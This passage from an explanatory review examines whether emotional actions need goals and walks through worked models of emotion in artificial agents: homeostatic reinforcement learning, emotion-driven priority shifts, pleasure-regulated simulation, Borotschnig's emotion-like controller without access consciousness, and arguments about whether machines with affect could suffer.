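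This conflicts with the common philosophical view that every action comes from a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Michael Smith defends that view with the example of a man who rolls around in his dead wife's clothes. Smith argues that the man wants to do this and believes that moving as he does will achieve it, while his grief explains why he has the desire. Others suggest a less obvious aim, such as expressing the emotion or, in anger, restoring one's standing.

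Wiegman (2020) objects in *Emotional Actions Without Goals* that it is too easy to invent a desire to fit each action. He describes an experiment in which researchers annoyed half of the participants with difficult anagrams, jarring music and an irritable experimenter. An assistant then read questions badly to half of each group and politely told them they had done worse than average. Finally, the participants rated the assistant, believing their ratings would affect her chances of an internship.

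Only participants who had been annoyed and had also experienced the assistant's mistakes rated her poorly. If anger had simply made them want to raise their standing at someone's expense, the annoyed participants should have rated her poorly even when she made no mistakes. If the poor ratings were meant to punish her mistakes, calm participants should have given them too. A defender of the status explanation could still say that the participants wanted to regain standing only from people who had offended them, but Wiegman doubts that this would also explain why someone kicks a door.

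Wiegman proposes that a goal is a single representation that both selects a behaviour, because the agent has information that the behaviour will bring the outcome closer, and determines when the behaviour should stop. In a simple form of anger, separate mechanisms may do these two things. The anger prompts a person to move against whatever seems to be in the way, but it may subside only when the people who slighted him show him more regard, for instance by apologising. Neither mechanism has to represent that shouting at someone will bring about that change.

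Wiegman would add a *forward model*, a component that predicts the effect of an action, for anger to have a goal of its own. Suppose a man is angry because his manager sent him a rude email. Without a forward model, he may snap at a colleague who asks a harmless question. If he can predict the effects of his actions, he may foresee that snapping at her will gain him nothing and that talking to the manager might bring an apology. The same anger can then motivate an action he chooses for its result.

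Even the man who snaps at his colleague knows something about what he is doing. Wiegman accepts that people adapt their aggression to the means available, such as a bad rating, a blast of noise or an overdose of hot sauce, and that this requires expectations. He compares them to a walker who has no destination but still places each foot carefully. But the bad rating may already meet Dickinson's two conditions for goal-directed action. The participants knew that it could harm the assistant, and if they gave it because they wanted to harm her, they acted for that outcome. Wiegman sets a higher standard by asking for a goal that explains the whole episode of anger.

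Scarantino and Nielsen, in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, divide Hursthouse's cases into actions that directly serve the aim of the emotion causing them and displaced actions, as when anger at one person is directed at another. They also argue that a belief and a desire are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause an emotional action. *Emotional actions* finds none of these philosophical accounts satisfactory and considers the debate a stalemate.

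The reply that an emotional action serves a hidden aim can mean two things. The aim might be an outcome the person represents without being fully aware of it. The action could then be goal-directed, and it should change if the person learns that it won't work or no longer wants the result. Or the aim might be only the effect for which the emotion evolved, such as getting others to treat the person better. The simulated foragers that spread out after eating had an aim only in this second sense.

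If an angry person stops banging doors once the right person apologises, that could help to show what satisfies her anger, but not why she banged the doors. She may have been trying to get an apology, or her anger may have driven her to keep banging until something ended the anger.

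## What each added layer changes: one agent worked through

A designer can add a forward model to an agent on a grid, or remove it, without changing the rest of the agent, which nobody can do with an angry man. The designer can then calculate what the agent will do at each stage. The calculation needs a number for how good a meal is, which should depend on how hungry the agent is.

### Reward as a fall in drive

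Most models of learning from reward simply assume that food is worth a certain amount. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive its worth from the state of the body. They treat that state as a point in a space with one dimension for each homeostatic variable. Drive is the distance between this point and the target:

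*D* = the *m*-th root of Σ|*h\** − *h*|ⁿ,

where *h* is the level of a variable, *h\** is its target, and the sum runs over all the variables. The reward of an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after).

Keramati and Gutkin need *n* > *m* > 1 to match how animals behave. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, an agent that is 6 units short of energy has a drive of √(6⁴) = 36. A meal of 2 units leaves it 4 units short, with a drive of 16, so the meal earns a reward of 20. The table gives the reward for the same meal in other bodily states.

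| Short of energy by | Short of water by | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 6 | 6 | 50.9 | 39.4 | 11.5 |

The meal is more rewarding when the agent is hungry, less rewarding when it is thirsty, and punishing when it is full. The formula also makes the agent cautious. If the agent is 6 units short, a meal of 2 units earns 20 and a meal of 4 earns 32, which is less than twice as much. The agent therefore does better with a certain 2 units than with an even chance of 4 units or nothing, which earns 16 on average.

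Keramati and Gutkin prove that the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its targets over time, as long as later rewards count for less. For example, the agent might eat a meal of 2 units now and one of 4 units at the next step, or wait one step before starting. Either way its drive falls from 36 to 0 and the rewards add up to 36, so without a discount it would have no reason to hurry, however hungry it was. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the total is 20 + 0.9 × 16 = 34.4 for eating at once and 31.0 for waiting.

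Because the agent learns from these rewards, it can also act before anything has gone wrong. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which animals received an injection of alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. On the first day their body temperature fell, but over eight days the fall disappeared. When the cue came without the alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned to do the same. Warming up at the cue kept its temperature closer to the target later, so this action acquired a higher value than doing nothing. The yard robot's hunger, by contrast, can only respond to a shortage that already exists. Even so, the simulated agent did not have to represent the coming drop in temperature, since a cached value for warming up at the cue would be enough.

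Food takes time to digest, so the agent has to estimate the fall in drive from taste and smell. This fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to work for water in the mouth but not for water that went straight to the stomach. The estimate can also be wrong. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a bonus to the reward for very tasty food. With a bonus of 5, the meal that gave the full agent a reward of −4 now gives it a reward of 1, so it keeps eating.

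The theory covers only rewards that correspond to a bodily variable, so it doesn't explain the rewards of novelty or company. Later papers apply it to salt appetite (*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*) and diet (*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*).

### An agent behind a wall

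An agent moves up, down, left or right on a large grid, one square at a time. It starts at (1, 0), 6 units short of energy, and food worth 2 units lies at (4, 0). A wall fills the squares (2, −1), (2, 0) and (2, 1). The smell of the food passes through the wall and has a strength of

10 ÷ (1 + *d*),

where *d* is the number of steps to the food if the wall were not there.

At (1, 0) the food is three steps away, so the agent smells 2.5. Each of the three open squares next to it is four steps from the food and smells 2.0. An agent that moves only towards a stronger smell therefore stays where it is. More hunger doesn't help. If hunger doubled the attraction of every smell, the agent would compare 5 with 4 and still not move.

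Frustration can help. It builds up while the agent is stuck, then makes the agent move at random until it wears off and the agent follows the smell again. The agent wastes a move if it walks into the wall, and it chooses at random between squares that smell equally strong. After one random move, the smell always leads it back to (1, 0). After two, it gets away 1 time in 16, and after three, 7 times in 64, or about 11 per cent. It only has to reach (2, 2), just above the wall, or the matching square below the wall, because from there the smell gets stronger with every step.

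Frustration that grows with each failure, and so takes longer to wear off, is therefore more useful than constant mild frustration. But the agent learns nothing from escaping, so if someone puts it back at (1, 0), its chances of escaping are the same as before.

### What a stored value leaves out

Cached values let the agent keep what it has gained. After each meal, someone returns it to (1, 0), just as hungry as before, and puts out new food. The agent stores a value for each move it makes, equal to any reward it gets plus 0.9 times the best stored value in the square it reaches. The first meal gives the last move a value of 20. On the next trip, the move before that gets 0.9 × 20 = 18. The shortest way round the wall takes seven moves, so if the agent happens to take that route every time, the first move gets a value of 20 × 0.9⁶, or about 10.6, on the seventh trip. An agent that took different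 routes or changed its values more gradually would need many more trips.

For the first six trips, the agent still starts out aimlessly, though it is learning throughout. People easily miss this kind of progress. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, examined comments such as "The robot is not learning here at all" from people who had watched a robot learn to clean a room on a grid. They propose that a robot should signal the average size of the recent corrections to its stored values. In their simulation, this signal was strongest near the rewards at first, and its peak later moved back to the beginning of the route.

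Now the food goes bad, and the agent learns this somewhere else, when the same kind of food makes it ill. None of its seven stored values changes, because none records which food the move leads to. If the agent goes by stored values alone, and stops when no move has a positive value, it walks the whole route and eats. That meal makes only the last move bad. On each later trip the agent stops one square sooner. It sets out seven times and walks 28 steps in all before the first move loses its value.

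### Predicting and searching

An agent with a model stores what each move leads to and works out how good that result would be now. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their agent that predicts the taste of the food an action will bring, then uses its present bodily state to calculate how far its drive would fall. An agent with only cached values can also respond to hunger, but it has to learn separately what each move is worth when it is hungry and when it is full. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends their theory to how the brain might adjust learned values to the body's present needs.

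If the agent can predict one step ahead, it refuses the spoiled food the first time it reaches (3, 0), as a rat stops pressing a lever for food that has made it ill. The agent's choice is goal-directed because it represents the outcome and no longer values it. But at (1, 0), it can predict only a collision with the wall or a move to one of three squares that smell worse than its current one. Gadanho's one-step rules had a similar limit.

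Goal-directed action and getting around obstacles are therefore separate abilities. The agent with cached values gets around the wall but walks to food that will make it ill. The agent with one-step predictions would avoid that food, but it never gets near it. An agent with both would take the first six steps using its cached values, then reject the seventh because of its prediction.

The detour first leads through squares where the smell is weaker, so to find it without practice, the agent has to search several steps ahead. That search requires a map of the wall.

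| Steps taken | Square | Smell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 2.5 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1.7 |
| 3 | (2, 2) | 2.0 |
| 4 | (3, 2) | 2.5 |
| 5 | (3, 1) | 3.3 |
| 6 | (3, 0) | 5.0 |
| 7 | (4, 0) | 10.0 |

The agent must search five steps ahead to find a smell stronger than the one at the start. If it searches again after every move, five steps are enough to get it to the food. Of the 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of five moves, only four end at a stronger smell. Of the 16,384 sequences of seven moves, six reach the food. The agent can avoid most of this work by recognizing when different sequences lead to the same square, since no more than 113 squares lie within seven steps. This could help much less on a map with more kinds of action, or one that kept changing.

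Even with a map, the agent needs hunger to value (4, 0) more than the many empty squares it could reach just as easily.

### Emotions that change priorities

Designers have tried to get some of the benefit of a long search from emotion. Antos and Pfeffer (2011), in *Using Emotions to Enhance Decision-Making*, built an agent that looks only one step ahead but whose emotions keep changing what it looks for. Each of its goals has a fixed value *v*, a priority *p* from 1 to 10, and a number *a* between 0 and 1 for how far the agent expects to achieve it. The agent predicts how each action would change these expectations, and chooses the action with the highest total of

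*a* × *v* × *p* ÷ 10.

Fear arises when the agent's expectation of achieving a goal drops sharply, and it raises that goal's priority. Hope arises when an expectation rises sharply. Boredom arises when the agent's results have hardly varied for ten rounds, and it changes the priorities at random, much as the yard robot's frustration changes its steering. Antos and Pfeffer also defined anger and sadness but did not test them.

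Suppose an agent wants to avoid danger and to eat, and gives each goal a value of 1 and a priority of 5. Running away would bring its expectations to 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for food, and eating would bring them to 0.4 and 0.9. Running scores 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 and eating scores 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65, so the agent eats. If fear raises the priority of safety to 8 and the agent's predictions stay the same, running scores 0.87 and eating 0.77, so it runs.

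One test was a gambling problem with five slot machines. Each machine could be in a good, medium or bad state, and all five kept changing state whether or not the agent played them. In general, the problem is too hard to solve exactly. Antos and Pfeffer compared their agent with three simple agents and with a set of rules that left a machine alone for a fixed time after it turned bad.

| Average payoff | 30 rounds | 100 rounds | 500 rounds | 1,500 rounds |
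|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-based agent | 3.64 | 3.26 | 3.07 | 3.17 |
| Learns each machine's payoffs | 3.15 | 2.93 | 2.32 | 2.22 |
| Switches after a sharp drop | 1.29 | 2.98 | 2.83 | 2.45 |
| Chooses at random | 1.91 | 3.03 | 1.94 | 2.37 |
| Best waiting rule, picked afterwards | 5.64 | 4.46 | 4.13 | 4.16 |

The emotion-based agent beat the three simple agents at every length of play. Antos and Pfeffer describe it as close to the best waiting rule, but that rule earned 31 per cent more over 1,500 rounds and 55 per cent more over 30. The comparison puts their agent at a disadvantage, because it could not have known which rule would turn out best. The random agent's results are a reason for caution about the whole table. Its average should hardly depend on how long it plays, yet it ranges from 1.91 to 3.03, so the machines may have differed from one column to the next. The emotion-based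 agent's results also depended on its emotion thresholds. Over 1,500 rounds, six versions averaged between 2.36 and 3.79, and the worst did no better than chance.

In the other test, the agent searched for food on a field of 100 squares with eight friends and eight enemies that looked alike. Meeting a friend added 100 points of health, and meeting an enemy took away 100. Fear after an injury made avoiding others more important, and hope after a pleasant meeting made it less important. The agent did better than a random agent and three scripted ones, and it came close to the best solution of a simplified version of the problem, which had 144 states instead of more than 8 million.

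The emotions probably helped because friends and enemies gathered in different parts of the field, so the last stranger the agent had met helped predict the next. Fear served as a memory of one encounter. But hope lowered a goal's priority in this test, whereas under Antos and Pfeffer's general definition it raises it. This weakens their claim that a designer can reuse the same emotions unchanged in a new problem.

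The agent shows how a change of priorities can make up for looking only a short way ahead. Because it predicts the effect of each action, it does not show what affect can do without cognition. Fear and hope would be of little use on the grid, since food is the agent's only goal and nothing about the food changes. Boredom might get the agent away from the wall if it had other goals that led it elsewhere.

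### Pleasure that sets how much to simulate

Joost Broekens, a computer scientist at Leiden, instead used emotion to decide how far an agent should think before acting. He first had to show that thinking ahead was useful. *Internal Simulation of Behavior Has an Adaptive Advantage* (Broekens, 2005) tested agents that learned the values of moves on small grids with food and lava. Some also simulated one step before acting. They ran a predicted move through the same memory that handled real moves, let the result influence the next choice, and then restored the old values. The simulation needed no separate planning system.

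In one task the agent had to cross a roadblock worth −0.5 to reach food worth 1.75. Before the agent has learned that food follows, the roadblock looks like a pure loss. If it simulates the crossing and includes the value of what comes next, the total is −0.5 + 1.75 = 1.25. Agents without simulation struggled badly if they forgot even slowly, because they lost parts of the route before the food's value had spread back along it. Agents that simulated all their predicted moves did best, or as well as any others, in nearly every setting. The benefit depends on values already stored for what lies beyond the simulated step, so the agent behind the wall gets no such help on its first day.

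Simulating everything takes effort, so Broekens and Verbeek (2005), in *Simulation, emotion and information processing*, let pleasure control the amount. They measured pleasure by comparing the agent's average reward over the last 50 or 100 steps with its average over a longer period:

pleasure = (recent average − long-term average + *fσ*) ÷ 2*fσ*.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the long-term rewards, and *f* sets how strongly pleasure responds. Pleasure stays between 0 and 1. If the long-term average is 0.2, σ is 0.4 and *f* is 1, a recent average of 0.4 gives a pleasure of 0.75, and a recent average of 0 gives 0.25. At a pleasure of 1 the agent simulates only the move that looks best, and at 0 it simulates every move it can predict.

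Halfway through the experiment, Broekens and Verbeek switched the agent from a food-finding task to the roadblock task without signaling the change. Its pleasure fell steeply, so it simulated more moves. As it mastered the new task, its pleasure recovered and it simulated fewer. It learned about as well as agents that always simulated everything, with about a third as many simulated moves.

This agent would score well on Scheutz's ratio of performance to cost, though Broekens and Verbeek counted only simulated moves and not the computation needed to track pleasure, which is probably small. They accept that their measure is closer to a mood than an emotion, since it reflects many events and is not about any of them. The agent can tell from its pleasure that things are going worse than usual, which is enough to make more thought worthwhile, but it learns nothing from it about the roadblock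 or the food.

### Whether feelings select the goals

The designer chose what counted as success for all of these agents. In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, the psychologist Amitai Shenhav argues that theories of human behaviour have a similar gap. Shenhav says they explain how someone concentrates on a grant application once she has the goal of finishing it, but not why she has that goal now or what makes her drop it to answer the phone.

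Shenhav proposes that affect alone drives all motivated behaviour, apart from reflexes and some habits. Every future state a person thinks of, such as missing the deadline, winning the grant or having lunch, comes with a feeling, which is stronger when the state seems likely or near. Each action open to her makes some of these states more likely and others less, and she does whatever leads towards better feelings and away from worse ones. If this keeps her writing all morning, her goal of finishing the application is a pattern an observer sees in her behaviour, not the cause of it.

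*A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect* (2026) reverses the order. Its agent starts with goals, each with a value, and its affect depends on how far those goals are from being fulfilled and how likely the available actions are to fulfil them. In this model, a student feels bad because she wants a high grade and has a low one, whereas for Shenhav she works for the grade because of how she expects to feel with and without it.

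Shenhav presented his hypothesis at a seminar in March 2026, which the organiser wrote up in *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026). One of Shenhav's students had asked people to list their goals for the coming day and say how good it would be to complete each one and how bad it would be not to. How bad it would be to leave a goal undone was a better predictor of whether they pursued it than how good it would be to complete it. This suggests that expected feelings influence which goals people act on. It is weaker evidence that feelings produce the goals, since the participants began by listing goals they already had.

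*Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* reports that the same brain circuits predict both people's behaviour and affective responses. Its data fit Shenhav's hypothesis, but they also fit the older view that the brain estimates value first and feelings reflect the result.

At the seminar, Rosa Cao asked whether someone who works on reinforcement learning could accept all of this by making affect the reward. Hadi reports that Shenhav partly agreed but saw a difference in how the agent chooses, because standard methods require the value of every action in advance. In Shenhav's account, a person predicts a few outcomes a short way ahead, acts, and predicts again, as the controller of a self-driving car does. Cao replied that the person would then have to know all the outcomes. Shenhav answered that the person needs to know only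 the outcomes that her current situation brings to mind.

If the agent behind the wall looks four steps ahead, expected affect gives it no reason to leave (1, 0), however often it looks again. A person in its place might skip the steps in between and think of the meal itself, but she would still need to know that walking away from the food makes the meal more likely. Shenhav's hypothesis therefore requires a good deal of cognition, even though it makes affect the only source of value.

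Eli Sennesh asked why there couldn't be several separate objectives, such as comfort and information. Shenhav answered that something would then have to decide between them, which would bring back the original problem, so he argued for a single kind of value across all outcomes. Shenhav's paper is less definite. It allows that feelings about different outcomes could influence behaviour side by side, without being converted to a common scale, and it leaves open how the brain would settle on an action.

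The hypothesis also predicts that reflexive and deliberate behaviour use the same representation of an outcome, so a change in the outcome's value should be available to both. The salt experiments are hard to reconcile with this prediction. A new need for salt immediately made a cue attractive to rats, but in other experiments it did not immediately change which actions they chose.

People who want things they don't expect to like are a more direct problem. *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished draft by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, discusses evidence that separate brain networks produce liking and wanting. Stimulating one area makes an animal eat more eagerly without any sign of greater pleasure, and stimulating another increases the signs of pleasure without making it eat more. In late stages of addiction, a person may work hard to get a drug he doesn't expect to enjoy. Habit cannot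 fully explain this, because he will try unfamiliar ways of getting the drug if the usual ones are unavailable. Carruthers concludes that the brain can create a goal without any anticipated good feeling.

Shenhav could reply that the addict takes the drug to avoid feeling worse, since Shenhav's account counts the bad feeling of an unsatisfied craving as a reason to act. Carruthers thinks the addict feels bad because he already has the goal of taking the drug and something is keeping him from it. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter would need to test whether people still pursue the drug when they expect neither pleasure from taking it nor distress from going without.

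## A recent design for emotion-like control without reasoning

To find the detour without practice, the agent behind the wall would need a map and would have to search several steps ahead. A designer who wanted to avoid both could instead add a memory that influences the agent's choices without giving it any facts about the past. In *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence*, Borotschnig (2025) sketched a controller that later developed into one with this kind of memory.

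### From thought experiment to specification

Like Toda, Borotschnig started from the idea that emotions evolved to help animals decide quickly. When a situation resembles an earlier one, the emotion from the earlier one returns and guides what the animal does. Reusing the old evaluation saves effort and usually leads to a good enough decision.

He presented the 2025 version as a thought experiment and wrote it in pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-English. The agent computes emotions from its needs, looks up similar past episodes, and reads the emotional labels it stored with them. It merges the two sets of emotions and uses the result to suggest actions. If the stakes are high and there is time, it also plans rationally. It estimates the outcomes of its options, picks one, acts, and compares the result with what it expected. Finally, it updates its emotions, mood, personality and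 memory, and a "dream" process reworks the memories offline.

An agent that plans and estimates outcomes has a good deal of cognition. *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, the version published in *AI & Society* in 2026, is much stricter about excluding it. The paper concerns *access consciousness*, which a mind has when information in it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. To show that emotion-like control can do without this, Borotschnig specifies a controller with eight features (A1 to A8) that he considers enough for such control, and four limits (R1 to R4) meant to prevent access consciousness. He describes the result as "too simple to be conscious yet rich enough to be emotional", but warns readers not to take the slogan too literally.

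### One decision in the yard

Suppose the yard robot gets this kind of controller. Its battery is low, and a dark sheet is flapping beside the charging plate. Its old wiring could leave it stranded in this situation.

The new controller first appraises the robot's needs. The low battery produces hunger, which favours a general policy of seeking, and the moving shape produces fear, which favours fleeing. The controller then includes these emotions in the description it matches against past cases in its memory, so a hungry robot tends to retrieve cases in which it was hungry.

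The controller also sorts the situation into a category, such as "something moving near power", and retrieves the affect stored with similar cases. In one case, on a windy day, the battery was almost flat, hunger outweighed fear, and the robot charged beside the sheet. In another, a dog knocked the robot over near the plate.

Borotschnig lets designers choose how to encode emotions. A simple scheme would multiply each past case's similarity to the present situation by the strength of its affect, then add the result to the score from present needs.

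| Source | Seek | Flee |
|---|---|---|
| Present needs | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Charged beside the sheet (similarity 0.8, strength 0.9) | 0.72 | 0 |
| Knocked over by the dog (similarity 0.3, strength 0.9) | 0 | 0.27 |
| Total | 1.22 | 0.97 |

The robot's needs alone would make it flee, but adding its memory makes it seek instead. If the moving thing were a dog, the two similarities would swap, and fleeing would score 1.42 against 0.77 for seeking.

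The controller translates the policy "seek" into a movement that suits the surroundings, such as driving forward onto the plate. "Flee" might mean reversing in the open yard but turning round in a corner. After the robot has moved, the controller appraises its needs again. If the battery is charging, the new affect is positive, and the controller stores it with the situation and the policy. The controller will then favour seeking more strongly the next time it detects a flapping sheet.

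### A hunch without a recollection

The controller gets only a hunch from its memory, consisting of an affect and a leaning. It doesn't get the details of the windy day, the sheet or the charge that followed. Similarly, a woman may feel uneasy with a new colleague because he resembles a teacher who used to humiliate her, a kind of carry-over that psychologists call *transference*. She may eventually work out whom he reminds her of and decide that the unease is unfair to him. The controller can't do this, because the remembered case never reaches the part that chooses.

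For the same reason, the robot has nothing to reason with. Suppose it learns at a second plate that a red light means the current is off, and then sees a red light on the first plate. To conclude that driving there is pointless, it would have to represent that driving there normally brings charge, but its hunch includes only a good feeling and a tendency to approach. The red light may make the situation resemble the bad experience at the second plate, which may put the robot off, but it would then be reacting to the resemblance and not to a predicted outcome.

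The controller would probably fail Adams and Dickinson's devaluation test too. Being made ill by a food in one place is not similar to pressing a lever for it in another, so the bad affect from the first situation would hardly influence the second. The two are connected by the fact that the lever brings that food, but neither a hunch nor a cached value includes this fact.

A hunch has some advantages over a single cached value. One bad encounter can immediately change the robot's behaviour in any situation similar enough to retrieve the memory of it. Because hunger is part of the match, the robot can also treat the same plate differently when its battery is full, if it has been there with a full battery before. An observer might take this for an understanding of what charging is for.

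### Whether matching by similarity is already cognition

The controller has cognition in Byrne's broad sense and none in Webb's. Its use of categories and stored cases counts as at least a little cognition in the ordinary sense, which includes using information about how things are. For example, a robot that backs away from a goat because the goat resembles a dog is using something it has learned about dogs.

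The design may involve more than a small amount of cognition, depending on how the controller describes a situation before it looks for a match. Borotschnig wants these descriptions to range from simple cues, such as facial features, to social structures, such as whether the agent is dealing with one person or a group. Recognising a group of people already takes some difficult perceptual work. If a designer used a camera and a large neural network to do it, most of the machine's cognition would take place before the emotional part began.

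Borotschnig treats his eight features as the minimum for emotion-like control, and regards anything with less as merely reactive. The features include categories, a memory of episodes, and behaviour that changes with experience, so he doesn't claim to have removed cognition. The original yard robot and Braitenberg's early vehicles would not meet this minimum. Neither would Scheutz and Sloman's foragers, although the foragers' hunger meets Scheutz and Sloman's own criterion for an affective state. If Borotschnig is right about the minimum, an agent with no cognition has no emotions in his sense, and his controller shows at most that emotion is possible without access consciousness.

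### The four limits

The limits are based on features that several theories associate with access consciousness. In global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. In higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the mind represents it. Borotschnig proposes tests for each limit.

| Limit | What it rules out | One way to check |
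|---|---|---|
| R1: no general workspace | a shared store that many different parts can read at once | count how many parts use each signal |
| R2: no representation of its own states | reports or ratings of its own states that influence its choices or learning | trace whether its inputs include its own state variables |
| R3: no autobiography | a lasting profile, or a history that joins episodes together | shuffle its history and see whether its decisions change |
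| R4: bounded learning | training that adjusts several parts together | alter one part and see whether another one drifts |

R2 is the hardest to apply. When hunger helps select past cases, the controller is using one of its own states to look something up. This stays within the limit only if tracking a need differs from representing that one has it. The difference is clear in a hand-built robot but could be much less clear in a large network that has learned its own codes.

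Some useful extensions respect all four limits. Borotschnig suggests that a slightly extended controller, perhaps one that stores longer episodes, could produce something like guilt. He mentions research showing that dogs' guilty looks depend on cues from their owners, which casts doubt on whether the dogs feel guilty. A dog might become uneasy when its owner is angry, feel the same unease in similar circumstances later, and look guilty because this has restored the bond before. It would not need to represent what it had done. A yard robot built this way could appear remorseful without making the judgement that remorse requires.

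Other extensions break the limits by degrees. Borotschnig grades systems on four scales, for broadcast, self-modelling, links across time and learning, and advises cautious designers to stay near the bottom of each. The yard robot would gain something from moving up any of them:

- With a wider broadcast, one alarm could slow the wheels, redirect the sensors and postpone charging all at once, and these parts could combine their responses in new ways.
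- With a model of its own states, the robot could register that its fear has usually been a false alarm on windy days, and give it less weight.
- If it could link episodes, it could treat a dog that has visited peacefully ten times since the accident as a changed dog, where a controller with separate cases only has ten good matches and one bad one.
- If all its parts learned together, its sensors could become better at telling a sheet from a dog, because the difference affects whether it gets to charge.

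None of the four limits concerns prediction. A designer could presumably add a component that predicts the result of one action and passes its output only to the part that chooses, without creating a workspace, a self-model or an autobiography. The robot could then perform goal-directed action and might still pass every test in the table. The controller cannot reason because it is restricted to hunches, and the four limits serve a different purpose.

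### A design argument

Borotschnig calls his controller a "separation witness", meaning a single example that has one property and lacks another. If his eight features amount to emotion-like control and his four limits exclude access, then a controller that satisfies both sets of conditions shows that emotion-like control does not require access. He has published reference implementations, so other people can run the design and test parts of it.

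Both conditions are open to dispute. LeDoux and a colleague define fear as the conscious feeling of being in danger, so by their definition no unconscious controller could be afraid, whatever it did. Borotschnig replies that such a definition settles the question in advance, whereas a minimum requirement leaves open whether emotions need something more. He invites critics to substitute their own lists of features and limits. If the separation held under many different lists, he thinks that would be strong evidence that basic emotions are logically independent of access consciousness. So far he has worked through only one list of features and one list of limits.

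Borotschnig does not measure how well the controller would perform. He aims for robustness by combining needs with memories, and he accepts that impulsive responses can be brittle when the surroundings change quickly or an opponent exploits them. A fair test would compare the controller with foragers that have hunger but no memory, first in Scheutz and Sloman's world and then in one where the food stays in place.

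Some evidence from other tasks suggests that emotional labels make a memory more useful. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Emotion*, describe a network that groups stored examples partly by their emotional content. It was 51.1 per cent accurate on one dataset and 89.3 per cent on another, compared with 46.1 and 80.0 per cent for a version without the labels. In a second system, a language model retrieved memories by emotional similarity as well as by meaning, and its accuracy on a personality benchmark rose from 0.375 to 0.5. Neither system had to keep itself alive, so the results provide little evidence about control.

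### Whether the controller could suffer

In 2025 Borotschnig argued that a machine matters morally for its own sake only if it has both affect and consciousness. A conscious machine without affect would be aware of what happened to it but indifferent, while a machine with affect but no consciousness would be an "affective zombie" that acts afraid or satisfied but feels nothing. He put his own controller in the second group because he considered it far too simple to be conscious.

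This use of complexity can only rule out consciousness, and Borotschnig admits that nobody agrees on which kind of complexity counts. He illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary system that is large, monitors itself, and reports that it is suffering because its fear signal is high. The report would not prove that the system feels anything, but its builders could no longer confidently rule that out. Even for simple systems, the argument works only if feeling needs a lot of machinery, and Merker and Panksepp's case for feeling below the cortex gives some reason to doubt that.

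In the more careful 2026 version, Borotschnig says that his limits are neither necessary nor sufficient for the absence of consciousness, and that passing the tests cannot certify that a system lacks it. The limits concern access, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished from *phenomenal* consciousness, or how a state feels to whoever is in it. A creature might be in pain without being able to report it, remember it the next day or think about it.

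Mark Solms, who together with Panksepp argued that the cortex is not the seat of consciousness, holds that feeling begins with affect. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) define a feeling by three characteristics. It has a valence, meaning that it is good or bad for the one who has it. A lack of oxygen is bad for an animal in a burning building, but not for the universe. It also has a distinct quality, because needs are not interchangeable. An animal that is 8/10 overheated and 8/10 suffocated can't save itself just by reducing the total of 16/20, since cooling down won't help it breathe. Finally, the need that is felt takes priority over other needs, which is why a lecturer may notice her full bladder only at the end of the lecture. They argue that there must be something it is like to be a system that registers its needs in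 this way. They also report that the philosopher Thomas Nagel regards an affective zombie as a logical impossibility.

Solms and colleagues have built a simulated agent on these principles. It has three needs and constantly adjusts its confidence in its plans for meeting them. It shows *hedonic place preference*. In animals, this means being drawn to pleasurable substances with no nutritional value, such as cocaine, and many scientists take it as a sign of feeling. Solms and colleagues write that when the agent makes a wrong inference about its needs, it registers the danger "in the form of distressing feelings". But they also ask how anyone could know whether it feels, and they look for the answer more in its structure and function than in its behaviour.

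On this view, R2 does little to rule out feeling. Solms and colleagues point out that their agent changes its plans in response to new observations without representing its own uncertainty. An agent could therefore satisfy their description of feeling without the self-representation that Borotschnig forbids. His controller might not satisfy it, since nothing requires the controller to track its confidence in its policies, but a designer could add that tracking without adding an autobiography or a general workspace.

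The case for feeling is weakest where it moves from "bad for the system" to "felt as bad by the system". A drought is bad for a plant, but few people conclude that the plant feels thirsty. Scheutz and Sloman's foragers keep hunger and thirst separate and prioritise the more urgent one, so they come close to having all three characteristics with only a few lines of arithmetic. Solms and colleagues observe that swapping someone's pleasure and pain would be disastrous, whereas swapping two colours might change nothing, but they concede that this shows only what an affect must be like *if* it is conscious. They also call some of their assumptions controversial.

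If machines with affect might suffer, that is a reason not to build them. In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, Scheutz weighs this against the harm that machines without affect can do to people. An elderly woman in pain may expect sympathy from the robot that helps her out of bed, and may take a blank response to mean that it doesn't care. A robot that only pretends to care might comfort her, but she could become attached to something that has no feelings for her and could exploit her attachment. Genuine affect would avoid the pretence, but the robot could then suffer.

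Scheutz concludes that building machines with genuine affect is the lesser evil. He gives five reasons:

1. Working models help scientists to test theories of human emotion.
2. Affect can produce adequate decisions when time and computing power are short.
3. It may steer a machine away from some unethical actions.
4. Sufficiently complex machines will develop affective states whether or not anyone intends it, much as a computer can get stuck shuffling data between memory and disk although nobody designed it to, so engineers need to understand such states.
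5. A machine that can be hurt is less likely to draw people into one-sided attachments.

The fifth reason openly trades possible machine suffering for less human suffering, but it seems hard to weigh the two without knowing how much a machine can suffer. The benefit to people is also uncertain. In an experiment described by Li and colleagues, people found a robot that apologised and showed emotion more personable than a neutral one, but took significantly longer to finish an assembly task with it.

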